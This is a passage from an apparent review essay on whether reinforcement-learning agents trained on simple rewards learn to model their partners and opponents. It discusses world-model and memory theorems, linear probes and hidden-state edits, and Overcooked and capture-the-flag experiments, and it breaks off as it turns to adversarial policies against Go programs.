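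They tested this in a small game called ForkWorld. The agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower end, depending on its goal. In some episodes, the game secretly swaps the up and down controls. Reaching the correct end adds 1 to the reward, and every step subtracts 0.01. Agents without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, although always taking the same branch would have succeeded 50% of the time. They often dithered at the fork or went back down the corridor until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, averaged over eight training runs for each design.

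Yamin and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, before any agent had evidence about the controls, the probe did no better than chance. On later visits, after the agent had tried an arm and come back, the probe was 97% to 100% accurate for agents with memory and still only 50% accurate for agents without it.

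The reward rule did not mention the controls, but the agents kept track of them because the controls affected which action was best. ForkWorld has only two goals, so it shows that varied hidden conditions can create a need for memory even when there are few goals. However, the hidden condition concerned the agent's own controls, so this is not evidence that agents learn about other agents.

### A partner of hidden type

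A partner's type could play the same role as the swapped controls. The illustration below uses the betting formula to give a sense of how much the type would matter, but it is not a theorem from either paper.

Suppose an agent earns a point whenever it chooses the same side as its partner. Partners of type A go left 80% of the time, and partners of type B go left 20% of the time. The two types are equally common and look alike. An agent that distinguishes the types goes left with A and right with B, and succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that doesn't distinguish them succeeds half the time whatever it does, because its gains with one type are offset by its losses with the other. Its normalised regret is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375.

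The formula gives the same answer. Here m = 0.3, so 4m/(1 + 2m) = 0.75, and an agent that chooses wrongly half the time has a regret of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If an agent's regret is at most 0.05, its probability of choosing wrongly is at most 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067. To choose wrongly that rarely, it must keep information in memory that distinguishes the two types.

These figures apply once the agent has seen enough of its partner to be nearly sure of the partner's type. After one round in which the partner went left, type A is 80% likely, and the chance of another left is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After two lefts in a row, the chance of a third is about 76%. An agent that ignored those two rounds would already be giving up about 35% of the success it could have had.

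The agent has to remember very little, though. It can keep a running count of lefts minus rights and copy whichever the partner has done more often, which is still only grade 1.

With different numbers, the agent doesn't even need to tell the types apart. If type A goes left 90% of the time and type B 60%, left is the best choice with both. Nayebi proves that simple bets reveal which option an agent should prefer but, in general, not the exact probabilities. Finer bets require more precise knowledge of those probabilities. For example, if the agent could instead take a lottery ticket with a 75% chance of winning, it should try to match a partner of type A but take the ticket with type B.

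The same reasoning extends to false beliefs. Suppose a partner goes wherever it last saw an object, and the agent earns points by meeting it there. Low regret then requires the agent to remember whether the partner saw the object being moved. But the agent could store this as a rule about lines of sight, without representing a belief as such.

### How far the theorems reach

World-model theorems require competence at far more goals than one simple reward supplies. The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts for each, their proof would need roughly 50,000 either-or goals to recover all the transition probabilities. An agent rewarded only with one point for a win has a single goal. It has no input for specifying another, and there is no reason to expect it to do well at one. Winning may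 depend on many lesser skills, but someone would have to show which facts about other players affect the score.

The memory theorems can apply to a single reward, as in the matching game, but they too assume that the agent succeeds. In Raileanu and colleagues' coin game, the agent without a built-in model may have had too much regret for any of these theorems to prove that it had learned its partner's colour.

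Nayebi also emphasises that the theorems only prove that an agent must represent the distinctions its tasks test. If all the partners in training require the same response, an agent can score perfectly without telling them apart, but it may then do badly with a new partner who requires a different one. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because the agent also has to know which features of the environment affect which others. Meeting a new partner is more like a change of environment than a new goal.

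Even when a theorem applies, it shows only what information an agent must have, not that the agent holds explicit beliefs about minds. Richens and colleagues say that their proof does not show whether an agent uses its world model to plan, or what the agent "knows" in any deeper sense. The theorems also set only a minimum, so an agent can know much more about others than its tasks require.

Opponents that learn create a further problem, because the world-model theorems assume that the probabilities in the environment never change. A learning opponent may become less likely to fall for a feint, for example. Counting the opponent's entire internal state as part of the environment could restore fixed probabilities, but most of that state would be hidden from the agent. The theorems also assume that the environment can return to its earlier states, which would be false if the opponent learned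 to recognise a feint and never forgot it.

### Ideal agents that predict each other without limit

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study how an ideal agent would deal with opponents that learn. They argue that standard reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked against opponents' past behavior, whereas an agent facing learners should predict what those learners will do next. The learners may also be predicting the agent, so a good prediction has to account for their predictions, which in turn account for the agent's, and so on without end.

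Their ideal agent is Bayesian. It starts by assigning a probability to every candidate universe in a very large set. Each candidate describes how everything behaves, including the agent itself, other agents and how those agents learn. The agent updates these probabilities after each observation and action. It is called "embedded" because it treats itself as part of the universe it predicts. If it assigned the true universe any positive probability at the start, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions converge on the correct ones, even if the other agents keep changing.

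A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when two such agents meet. Suppose each agent has a list of strategies the other might use and works out its own best strategy. Agent 1's best strategy may be missing from agent 2's list. Adding it changes what agent 2 expects and therefore agent 2's best strategy, which may now be missing from agent 1's list. Fixing that list changes agent 1's best strategy again. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this endless revision by constructing a set of universes that already includes agents reasoning about that same set. Their agents then predict each other consistently to unlimited depth, well beyond grade 4.

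An embedded agent can also use its own behaviour as evidence about agents that resemble it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent facing an exact copy of itself expects the copy to choose as it does, which gives it a reason to cooperate. Self Other-Modeling relies on a similar assumption.

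Trained networks do not have this unlimited foresight. No computer can run the ideal agent exactly, and Meulemans and colleagues think practical approximations will probably lack a grain of truth. The proof also assumes that all the agents share an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The oracle makes the agents' predictions consistent in advance, and separately trained networks have no equivalent.

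Networks also learn differently from the ideal agent, which updates exact probabilities over its whole life. Developers usually train networks through many small adjustments on batches of separate episodes. Making a network approximate the ideal well enough to anticipate other learners remains an open problem, although *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies a practical form of inference about other players.

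Like ToMnet, the ideal agent predicts others by design, and it would do so even if they had no effect on its reward. So even a perfect approximation of it would not show that reward alone produces models of others.

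## Experiments that read other agents' traits from a network's internal state

Theorems set a minimum for what a successful agent must remember. To find out what a particular trained network does remember, researchers record its internal activity and look for information about the other agents in it. They mainly use linear probes, which also detected the swapped controls in ForkWorld.

### How a linear probe works

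Suppose an agent in a cooking game has a hidden state of only three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃. (Real networks usually have a hundred or more.) A researcher lets the agent play many episodes with fast and slow partners and records its hidden state halfway through each one. A learning algorithm then looks for weights that separate the two groups. It might settle on

score = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1,

with a positive score meaning that the partner is fast. The hidden state (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.6, so the probe classes that partner as fast. The state (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) scores −0.9, which means slow. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right in episodes that played no part in choosing the weights.

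Probes are deliberately simple, because a large network could compute a partner's speed from a recording of the kitchen, and its success would reveal little about the agent. A weighted sum can compute very little, so if it succeeds, the agent's internal state must already contain the information in an easily read form. Failure proves less, because the agent may store the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

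A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. If 80% of partners are fast, a probe that always outputs "fast" is right 80% of the time. A probe that is right 90% of the time has achieved half of the possible improvement, since (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Researchers can also train a probe on the agent's raw input, to check that the probe does better with the network's internal state, or on an untrained network of the same design. The untrained network is a useful comparison because even random connections combine inputs and, in a network with memory, keep some trace of past ones.

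Even a perfect probe shows only that a network's hidden state contains information about another agent, and information the network doesn't use does not amount to a model of that agent. For example, a fast partner fills the pot sooner, so a probe may be able to read the partner's speed from the hidden state of an agent that tracks the pot, even if that agent bases its actions only on the pot.

To test whether the agent uses the information, a researcher has to change it and watch what the agent does. In the example, raising h₁ from 0.3 to 1.1 in the state recorded with the slow partner changes the score from −0.9 to 0.7. If the agent then behaves as it does with fast partners, the information affects its choices. The researcher should also try an equally large change in a random direction, because any large enough change can disrupt an agent's play.

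### Destinations and flags

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, which extends a workshop paper from 2018, studied three agents that had to cover three landmarks, one each. At every step, the reward was

r = −Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ − c,

where dᵢⱼ measures how far agent j is from landmark i, and c counts collisions. The rule is short, but the reward is dense, because it changes as the agents move.

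The agents had no memory. Each saw its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents, and passed these 14 numbers through two layers of 128 units. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the agents, ran 4,000 more episodes and trained probes to predict which landmark each of the other agents would end up covering.

The agents developed favourite landmarks, and in one training run an agent went to the same one 99% of the time. This made the probe results misleading, because a probe could predict that agent's destination without reading anything from the network. The researchers therefore probed agents whose order they had shuffled in every training episode, which removed most of these preferences.

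Probes on the first layer identified the right landmark 55% to 80% of the time, depending on the point in the episode. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and probes trained on the raw observations did little better. So the network had turned positions into a form that better indicated destinations, although an untrained first layer might have done part of this too. Accuracy never reached 100%, and Matiisen and colleagues suggest that it didn't need to, because each agent could know whether its own landmark would stay free without knowing where each of the others was going.

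Knowing a partner's destination would put this at grade 2, but it is information about a goal only in a weak sense. The agents judged the destination from a single snapshot, and guessing the closest landmark would often be right. An agent without memory could not watch a partner pursue a landmark and then expect it to keep doing so after someone had blocked the way.

The agents also coped poorly with some new partners. The researchers replaced two of the three agents with programs that each went straight to a fixed landmark. Agents trained without shuffling covered all three landmarks in 55% of episodes with their usual partners but in 31% with these programs. For agents trained with shuffling, the figures were 43% and 40%. The agents trained without shuffling did especially badly when the only free landmark was their least favourite, even though the programs' destinations were not hard to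 work out.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues probed agents in a much more complicated game, a version of capture the flag in which two teams compete for five minutes on randomly generated maps. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it to its own base while its team's flag is there. A carrier who is tagged drops the flag. The agents saw only the pixels on their own screens, and the researchers trained a population of 30 together, in teams of two.

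DeepMind's successful agents earned internal rewards for 13 kinds of game event, and an evolutionary process adjusted the value of each event to favour agents that won. Six of the 13 events were things that a teammate or the opponents did with a flag, so the rewards that shaped these networks referred directly to other players. DeepMind (2019) described the agents as learning from one signal per match, whether their team had won. That signal is sparse and simple, but it did not train the networks directly. A self-play agent that received only +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss learned nothing.

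The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five moments between the recent past and the near future, which gave 200 facts to probe for. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random moment when the fact was true above a random moment when it was false, so guessing would score 50%. Probes for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91% on the agent trained with diverse partners and 70% on an agent trained by self-play on the game's standard points. The two agents also differed in memory design and rewards, so the gap can't be attributed to partner diversity alone.

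One unit in the network was active if and only if the agent's teammate was carrying the flag. After about 45,000 training games, this information was spread across many units, but by around 200,000 games a single unit encoded it. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report changing that unit's activity to see whether the agent played differently.

These facts concern other players' current situations, and players could see some of them, such as flag status, on their screens. An agent can know that a teammate has the flag without knowing anything about the teammate's skill or habits, so this knowledge falls short of grade 1.

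### Recognising a kind of opponent

In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo (2022) trained a recurrent network to play matching pennies. Two players each choose one of two pennies, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The reward was a fixed amount for each win, which made it simple but not sparse. The network's only input was its own last choice and whether it had won, so any information about its opponent had to come from its memory of earlier rounds.

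The researchers programmed 503 opponents in eight families and used 310 of them, from three families, for training. One family repeated a fixed pattern of up to six choices. Another chose partly at random, with odds that depended on recent choices and results. The third looked for habits in the network's choices and exploited them. A player can win every round against the first family by learning the pattern, but against the third it can do no better than choose at random and win half the time. During training, a new opponent could replace the old one every 150 rounds without announcement.

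The network adapted within about 20 rounds of a change of opponent. By then, a probe could identify the opponent's family from the hidden state with 95% accuracy, rising to 100% after 50 rounds, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common families. The same probe still worked after the network had spent 450 rounds playing other opponents, so the network must have represented each family similarly whenever that family returned.

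That alone could be a by-product. A network that remembers winning almost every recent round is in a different state from one that remembers winning half of them, whether or not it uses the difference to identify opponents. Ostrow and colleagues therefore changed the hidden state. They took the directions that the probe used and replaced the values along them with values typical of another family:

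s′ = s + Wᵀ(ĉ − Ws).

Here s is the hidden state, Ws gives its current values along the opponent directions, and ĉ gives the values the researchers wanted. The bracketed term is the required change, and Wᵀ converts it into a change in the hidden state. The researchers made the opponent directions perpendicular to the direction that determines which penny the network chooses, so the edit could not directly push the network toward either penny. The network's reward still dropped to the level of random play.

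This is good evidence that an agent trained on reward acts on its information about an opponent. It would be stronger if Ostrow and colleagues had also reported the effect of an equally large change in a random direction, and had shown that the network switched to the strategy that would suit the substituted opponent. A lower reward alone could reflect a general loss of skill.

They also examined how the network represented the 193 opponents it had not faced in training. To reduce the influence of the last few rounds, they averaged its hidden state over 64 short sequences of choices and results. For 129 of these opponents, the average was close to the one for some familiar opponent, which suggests that the network treated most new opponents as familiar ones. For 42, the average was not close to the one for any familiar opponent or for the nearest equivalent in a familiar family.

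An opponent's family is a type, so this is grade 1, even for opponents that exploit the network's habits. To play well against such an opponent, the network only has to recognise its kind and choose at random. It doesn't have to represent the statistics that the opponent holds about it, as a grade 4 agent might.

### How fast a partner works

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering soups. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, divided the work into two subtasks, loading ingredients into a pot and serving (fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering the soup). Each partner had a separate waiting time between actions for each subtask. For example, a partner might load quickly, waiting 1 step between actions, but serve slowly, waiting 9. The agent could not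 see these waiting times and had to infer them from how the partner behaved.

During training, partners drew each waiting time from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, which allows 36 combinations. In tests, they drew from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. The agent always waited 2 steps. It was a recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers, and it had an extra action that set which subtask its partner worked on. This made it useful to know what the partner was good at, although training did not require the network to predict or describe its partner.

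When the researchers made the agent faster, it learned a policy that ignored the partner's abilities. It struggled to learn an effective policy when they made it slower.

At the chosen speed, the agent produced more soup across five kitchens than either an agent without memory or a recurrent agent trained with one unchanging partner. It was also better at keeping partners on the subtask they did faster.

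#### Three training conditions

To find out what had led the agent to learn about its partners, the researchers compared recurrent networks from three training conditions:

- Varied partners, with the power to assign their subtasks.
- A single partner throughout training.
- Varied partners, without the power to assign subtasks. The partner changed subtask halfway through, so that the agent could still observe its speed at both.

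The researchers recorded hidden states from 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in each kitchen and averaged them from the start of the episode up to a given time. Separate probes predicted the partner's speed at each subtask, and the score accounted for how far off a wrong answer was. The baseline was a probe trained on random numbers.

At the start of an episode, no probe beat the baseline, as expected, because the agent had not yet seen its partner do anything. Accuracy then rose in all three conditions. It rose most for agents that had varied partners and could assign work, less for agents trained with a single partner, and least for agents that had varied partners but could not influence them.

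So meeting varied partners was not enough to make the agent's memory represent their abilities prominently. The agent also had to face a decision that depended on those abilities. This agrees with the memory theorems, which require an agent to distinguish two histories in its memory only when they call for different actions.

The single-partner result is also a reason to be cautious about probes. Agents trained with one partner had no need to tell partners apart, yet a probe could partly predict a new partner's speed from their hidden states. A hidden state that tracks the cooking will contain information about the partner's speed, whether or not the agent has learned to use it. A comparison with random numbers cannot show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from this information. An untrained recurrent network would have been a better baseline.

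It is also unclear what the agents in the first condition remembered. Suppose an agent has told a slow server to load the pot. If the agent's hidden state records that instruction, a probe can predict something about the partner's speed from the instruction alone. The agent would have adapted to its partner, but it might have stored "keep this partner on ingredients" rather than "this partner takes nine steps to serve".

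The researchers' test of the probes leaves a similar doubt. They trained the probes on 16 of each partner's 20 episodes and tested them on the other 4, so every partner in the test had also appeared in training. With 128 inputs and only 46 partners, a linear classifier can often learn an arbitrary label for each partner. High accuracy would then show that the agent's memory distinguishes its partners, but not that it arranges them by speed.

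Mon-Williams and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the hidden states, and partners were most clearly ordered by relative speed in the first condition. This suggests that the hidden states are organized by relative speed, but a stronger test would be to train the probe without some combinations of speeds and check whether it could still decode them.

The agent also received more than a sparse reward during training. For the first 5 million of 15 million steps, it earned gradually shrinking bonuses for putting onions in the pot and for cooking a soup with the right ingredients. After that, it was rewarded only for delivering soups. The bonuses were not based on the partner's speed, but they helped the agent learn to cook, and the experiment does not show that it would have reached the same policy or the same memory without them. The researchers also trained each agent five times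 per kitchen and kept the run with the highest reward, so the results describe successful runs rather than typical ones.

#### A change of partner, and agents without vision

In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent with a partner whose abilities changed at unpredictable times in half of the episodes. They then tested the agent in three kitchens where the partner was always faster at loading for the first 300 steps and faster at serving for the last 300. Soup production fell at the change and then recovered. The agent kept its partner mostly on loading before the change and mostly on serving afterwards. Its hidden state also moved toward the region it occupied in episodes where the partner was a fast server from the start.

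This rules out the possibility that the agent forms one early impression of its partner and never revises it. It doesn't show that the change in the hidden state caused the new assignments, since both could result from what the agent saw in the kitchen.

In the last experiment, the agent could observe only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. Its partner worked only on ingredients and varied in how often it acted at random. With six new partners in five kitchens, agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. Recurrent agents trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08.

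Mon-Williams and colleagues interpret this as partner modelling without vision, but for this experiment they report only the number of soups, with no probe results. A simpler possibility is that an agent that cannot see the pot could try to fill a bowl and fetch more onions whenever that failed. This routine would help with an unreliable partner without requiring the agent to represent the partner. An agent without memory would do badly even with this routine, because it could not remember what it had just tried. The test partners were also either very reliable (at most 10% random actions) or very unreliable (at least 90%), so an agent would not have needed to make fine distinctions.

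In the main experiment, the partner's speed was a lasting trait that the agent had to discover by observation, so the finding is grade 1. The partners' goal was always to make soup, and the agent had no reason to infer a different one.

#### Adding a prediction task

A later Overcooked study by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined varied partners with varied kitchens. The partners differed in skill because they were saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training. A linear classifier could predict a partner's stage from the agent's internal state with better than chance accuracy, and its accuracy improved during the episode. The classifier did no better than chance on an agent that had trained in varied kitchens but only by self-play.

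The researchers also applied the classifier while people played with the agent. Its results loosely matched the players' self-reported experience with Overcooked. Players it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience on average.

The agent's behaviour also varied with its partner's skill. In one situation, the agent put an onion in the nearer pot if its partner was well trained, apparently leaving the other pot for the partner to fill. If the partner was poorly trained, the agent tended to put the onion in the other pot, so that at least one soup would get made.

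This result is again grade 1, and it is less informative about what reward alone can do, because the network was also trained to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does next. The comparison agent had neither the varied partners nor the prediction task, so we can't tell which of them made the partner's skill readable. Zhang and colleagues also did not change the agent's internal estimate of skill to see whether the agent would choose a different pot.

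### Does a sparse reward teach a hidden fact, and does the agent use it?

None of these experiments used only a sparse reward throughout. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) did, but the hidden fact was the state of a simple machine rather than anything about another agent.

In one of Allchin's tasks, the agent chooses about half of the digits in a sequence of zeros and ones, and chance chooses the rest. The only reward is one point at the end if the number of ones is even. The agent sees every digit but has to remember whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Because the machine is fully known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable success rate.

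With a weak learning algorithm, a recurrent agent did no better than random play, and a probe found almost no trace of the count, even after five times as much training. With a stronger algorithm, the agent earned about 80% of the best achievable reward, compared with 67% for random play, and the probe beat its baseline by 13 to 20 percentage points. The same kind of network learned to output the count perfectly when Allchin trained it on the right answers, so it was able to store more than it learned from the sparse reward.

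He then tested 153 randomly generated machines. In 106 of them, the probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over its baseline. Agents earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward in only two of those 106. So agents that had not learned the hidden state usually had not learned the task either.

Agents had the most trouble with machines in which no input erases the past, so the whole history still matters. They failed to learn the state in 86 of 103 such machines and in 20 of the 50 others. If this carries over to partners, agents should learn a trait more easily when it is visible in every round than when they can identify it only by combining all the rounds so far.

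Allchin also edited hidden states to test whether agents used the information the probe could read. In one task, the agent earned a point if the sequence ended in 101. Allchin trained it five times from different random starting points, changed its hidden state to represent a different state of the machine, and checked whether its preferred digit changed to the right one for the new state. This happened in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for a random change of the same size. Agents from three of the five runs responded more to the meaningful change than to the random one.

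Agents with the same reward and training can thus differ in whether they use information that a probe can find, although the two unresponsive runs might have used another copy of it that the edit did not change. When Allchin gave seven agents extra training in predicting the machine's state, the edit had the expected effect in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random changes.

Few people have done this kind of work on interacting agents. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call such research "anecdotal" in their field and recommend borrowing methods from the study of image and language models. Interaction also complicates the work, because once an edit changes one move, the other agent responds and the rest of the game changes.

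In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found a direction in each language model's internal activity that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones. They removed this direction every time the model chose a move, throughout entire games of repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models then switched between cooperating and defecting more often. A similar experiment in Overcooked would change the agent's apparent memory of its partner's speed and test whether the agent moved the partner to the other subtask.

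### Why none of these findings reaches false belief

None of these probes tested whether an agent represented another agent's false belief, and most of the tasks gave agents no reason to do so. In the main Overcooked experiment, the partners were networks without memory that reacted to the current state of the kitchen, so they could not hold an outdated belief about it. In the landmark-covering task, all the agents could see everything.

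Capture the flag offers a better opportunity, because players have limited views and can remember where things were. An opponent who sees the agent's teammate carry a flag into a corridor might run to block the far end, unaware that the teammate has turned back. A probe for grade 3 would have to predict where the opponent last saw the teammate, using only moments when the teammate had since gone elsewhere. The experiment would also have to rule out that the agent was just remembering its own last sighting of the teammate. Researchers would then change the agent's record of the opponent's last sighting, leave the teammate's true position unchanged, and check whether the agent went to intercept the opponent where the opponent would wrongly search.

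## Tests with unfamiliar partners and opponents

An agent can have accurate information about the partners it trained with and still do badly with a new one. Testing it with unfamiliar agents helps to distinguish habits suited to its training partners from an ability to learn about whichever agents are present.

### Acting on what a competitor can see

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues turned the chimpanzees' food competition into a training task. A grid held a subordinate agent, a dominant agent and one piece of food. The subordinate gained 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant couldn't see it, lost 1,000 for eating it if the dominant could, and lost 0.1 for each step. The dominant stood still and saw everything in the half of the grid it faced. The subordinate also saw only what was in front of it, so it had to work out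 from the dominant's position and direction whether the food was safe to eat, then remember the answer while it moved.

The researchers varied how the subordinate saw and moved. Its view was either a fixed map or a picture centred on itself, and its moves were either compass directions or "forward", "left" and so on. After 20 million steps of training, the agent with a self-centred view and self-centred moves took the food in 93% of the cases where it was safe and left it alone in 99% of those where it wasn't. The other three combinations learned far less well, and one took safe food only 33% of the time. (The paper gives both 78% and 33% for the combination of map and compass, so one of those labels must be wrong.)

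Working out what the dominant could see was easier than turning that knowledge into movement. A similar network trained directly on the right answers exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the data with the map view, but reached only about 83% after twenty with the self-centred view. An agent that sees food straight ahead can move towards it with a "forward" action, but to use a "north" action it must first know which way it is facing. Probes on three of the four kinds of agent could detect whether the dominant saw the food, so at least two kinds had this information and still performed poorly.

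This is evidence that reward can teach an agent to act on another's line of sight, but the reward rule depended on what the dominant saw, so the training signal came close to indicating the right answer. The test also didn't use unfamiliar opponents. The successful agent's task had about 26,000 possible starting arrangements, and 20 million steps allow at least 200,000 episodes, so each arrangement came up more than seven times on average in training. Labash and colleagues call the result "level 0" perspective taking, meaning that the agent behaves as if it knows what another can see, but only after long practice at the same task.

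### Cooks that play well with copies of themselves

A partner that moves and has habits of its own is a harder test. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the simplified Overcooked kitchens that many later researchers have used. They trained agents by self-play, one kitchen at a time. Both cooks received 20 points for each soup, plus some early bonuses that shrank to zero. The researchers also recorded about 16 games between human players in each kitchen and trained networks on them to stand in for people by imitating their play. One imitator could serve as a training partner, and another, trained on different games, was kept for testing.

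The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the test imitator, they struggled to match what an imitator achieved in their place. An agent trained alongside the other imitator did much better. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with an imitator again earned more than the self-play agents, though by a smaller margin. That result excludes 41 games that were cut short or in which the person made no attempt to cooperate. With those games included, the lead over ordinary self-play was not quite statistically significant.

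In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it kept trying to go round in one direction and collided with people until they gave way. Carroll and colleagues also used the self-play agents' policies to predict what people would do, and the predictions were poor. A policy tuned to play with a copy of itself works like a bad model of a person, whether or not the network represents its partner.

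They argue that wrong assumptions about the other player do less harm in competition than in cooperation. Suppose an agent in a two-player zero-sum game chooses the move that guarantees it at least 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the agent might get 7. Now suppose two partners share a score, and the agent chooses the move that would earn them 8 points if its partner responds correctly. If the partner does something else, they might get only 1, so it helps to know what the partner is likely to do.

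### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for these failures. A new partner leaves plates on different counters and stands in unusual places, so the agent ends up in situations it never practised. It could fail in those situations even if it knew everything about its partner.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents separately, collected situations that arose when these agents played each other, and started later training games from those situations. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, so it had no chance to learn a stranger's habits. The table gives the average scores of ordinary self-play agents and agents trained from varied starts, both when playing with copies of themselves and when playing with strangers.

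| Kitchen | Ordinary: copy | Ordinary: strangers | Varied starts: copy | Varied starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Most of the agents' difficulty with unfamiliar partners disappeared without anyone teaching them about such partners. An agent's score with a new partner, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether it has a model of others.

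However, the unfamiliar partners here were agents trained by the same method, and they may share habits that people don't have. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the agents did no worse with unfamiliar partners, but Carroll and colleagues saw a self-play agent in the same kitchen wait at one pot while a person filled the other.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that all five of these kitchens offer only onions and one recipe, so the only uncertainty about a partner is where it will go. Gessler and colleagues therefore designed new kitchens in which one cook has information the other lacks. In one kitchen, only one cook can see which soup to make, and delivering the wrong soup loses points. That cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, but pressing it also loses points.

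Self-play pairs avoided the penalty for pressing the button by inventing private codes that strangers couldn't read, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In the simpler version of this kitchen, self-play agents averaged 154 points with a copy and −55 with strangers. Training from varied starts raised the score with strangers only to −17. In another kitchen without a button, cooks could learn the recipe only from each other's actions and from whether a delivery succeeded. Scores there fell from 145 with a copy to −81 with strangers, or −55 with strangers after training from varied starts. Varied starts gave agents more practice in unusual situations but didn't teach them what a stranger's actions meant.

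### Training with more varied partners

One remedy is fictitious co-play, in which an agent trains with many partners, all of them self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. In the kitchen with the button, this raised the average score with unfamiliar partners to 46, but the agents scored only 64 with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues suggest that the agents trained with too few partners.

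Training partners can also be too alike. *PopGen* (2026) reports tests with scripted partners that do only part of the job. When the partner fetched dishes and served but never handled onions, self-play agents put no onions in the pot either, so the pair made no soup. An agent trained with a more diverse population added about five onions per episode. When the partner filled the pot but never started it, the self-play agent picked up a dish 22 times per episode and served nothing. Agents trained by fictitious co-play also kept handling dishes regardless of what their partner did.

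A simple reward can limit how varied the training partners are. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained on the game's reward all learn to make onion soup, although they may go about it differently. An agent that has practised only with these partners then spoils the plan of a person who dislikes onions and reaches for tomatoes.

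Zhang and colleagues tested their Overcooked agent, which had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, in games with 73 people. In two kitchens it had never trained in, it scored higher than agents from five other methods, and players rated it the most adaptable. They also tried a simpler game, in which two agents score only when both stand on the same one of two goals. When both the partner and the layout were new, agents that had trained in many layouts but only with copies of themselves scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent. Removing the method's added prediction task lowered scores with unfamiliar partners, so the task accounts for part of this success. Agents trained with another method, described in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), generally scored lower with people than with AI partners, which its developers attribute to differences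 in players' experience of the game.

Programs written by language models have since succeeded in the kitchens with hidden recipes. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a model the rules and two hours to write a program that would work well with unfamiliar partners. The model could test its program only with a copy of that program. In the kitchen with the button, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 138 points with a copy and 137 with programs that the same model had written in separate sessions. In the kitchen without a button, they averaged 161 and 155. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together. Some programs signalled what they were going to do, detected when the partner departed from an agreed routine, and settled on a new one.

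This provides little evidence about what agents can learn from reward alone, because the language models had already trained on human text and their weights never changed during the task. They may also have coordinated partly through knowledge they shared from that training. But Chirra and colleagues' comparison of two simple objectives is directly relevant. They also asked the same models to write programs that scored as highly as possible with a copy. More capable models wrote programs that scored higher with a copy but lost more with strangers. Both objectives can be stated in one sentence, and they differed in whom the program had to work with.

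### Go programs and the opponents that beat them

Carroll and colleagues' argument implies that competitive programs should be safer against unfamiliar opponents, but the guarantee holds only for an equilibrium strategy, which self-play may not find. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by self-play and is far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo.

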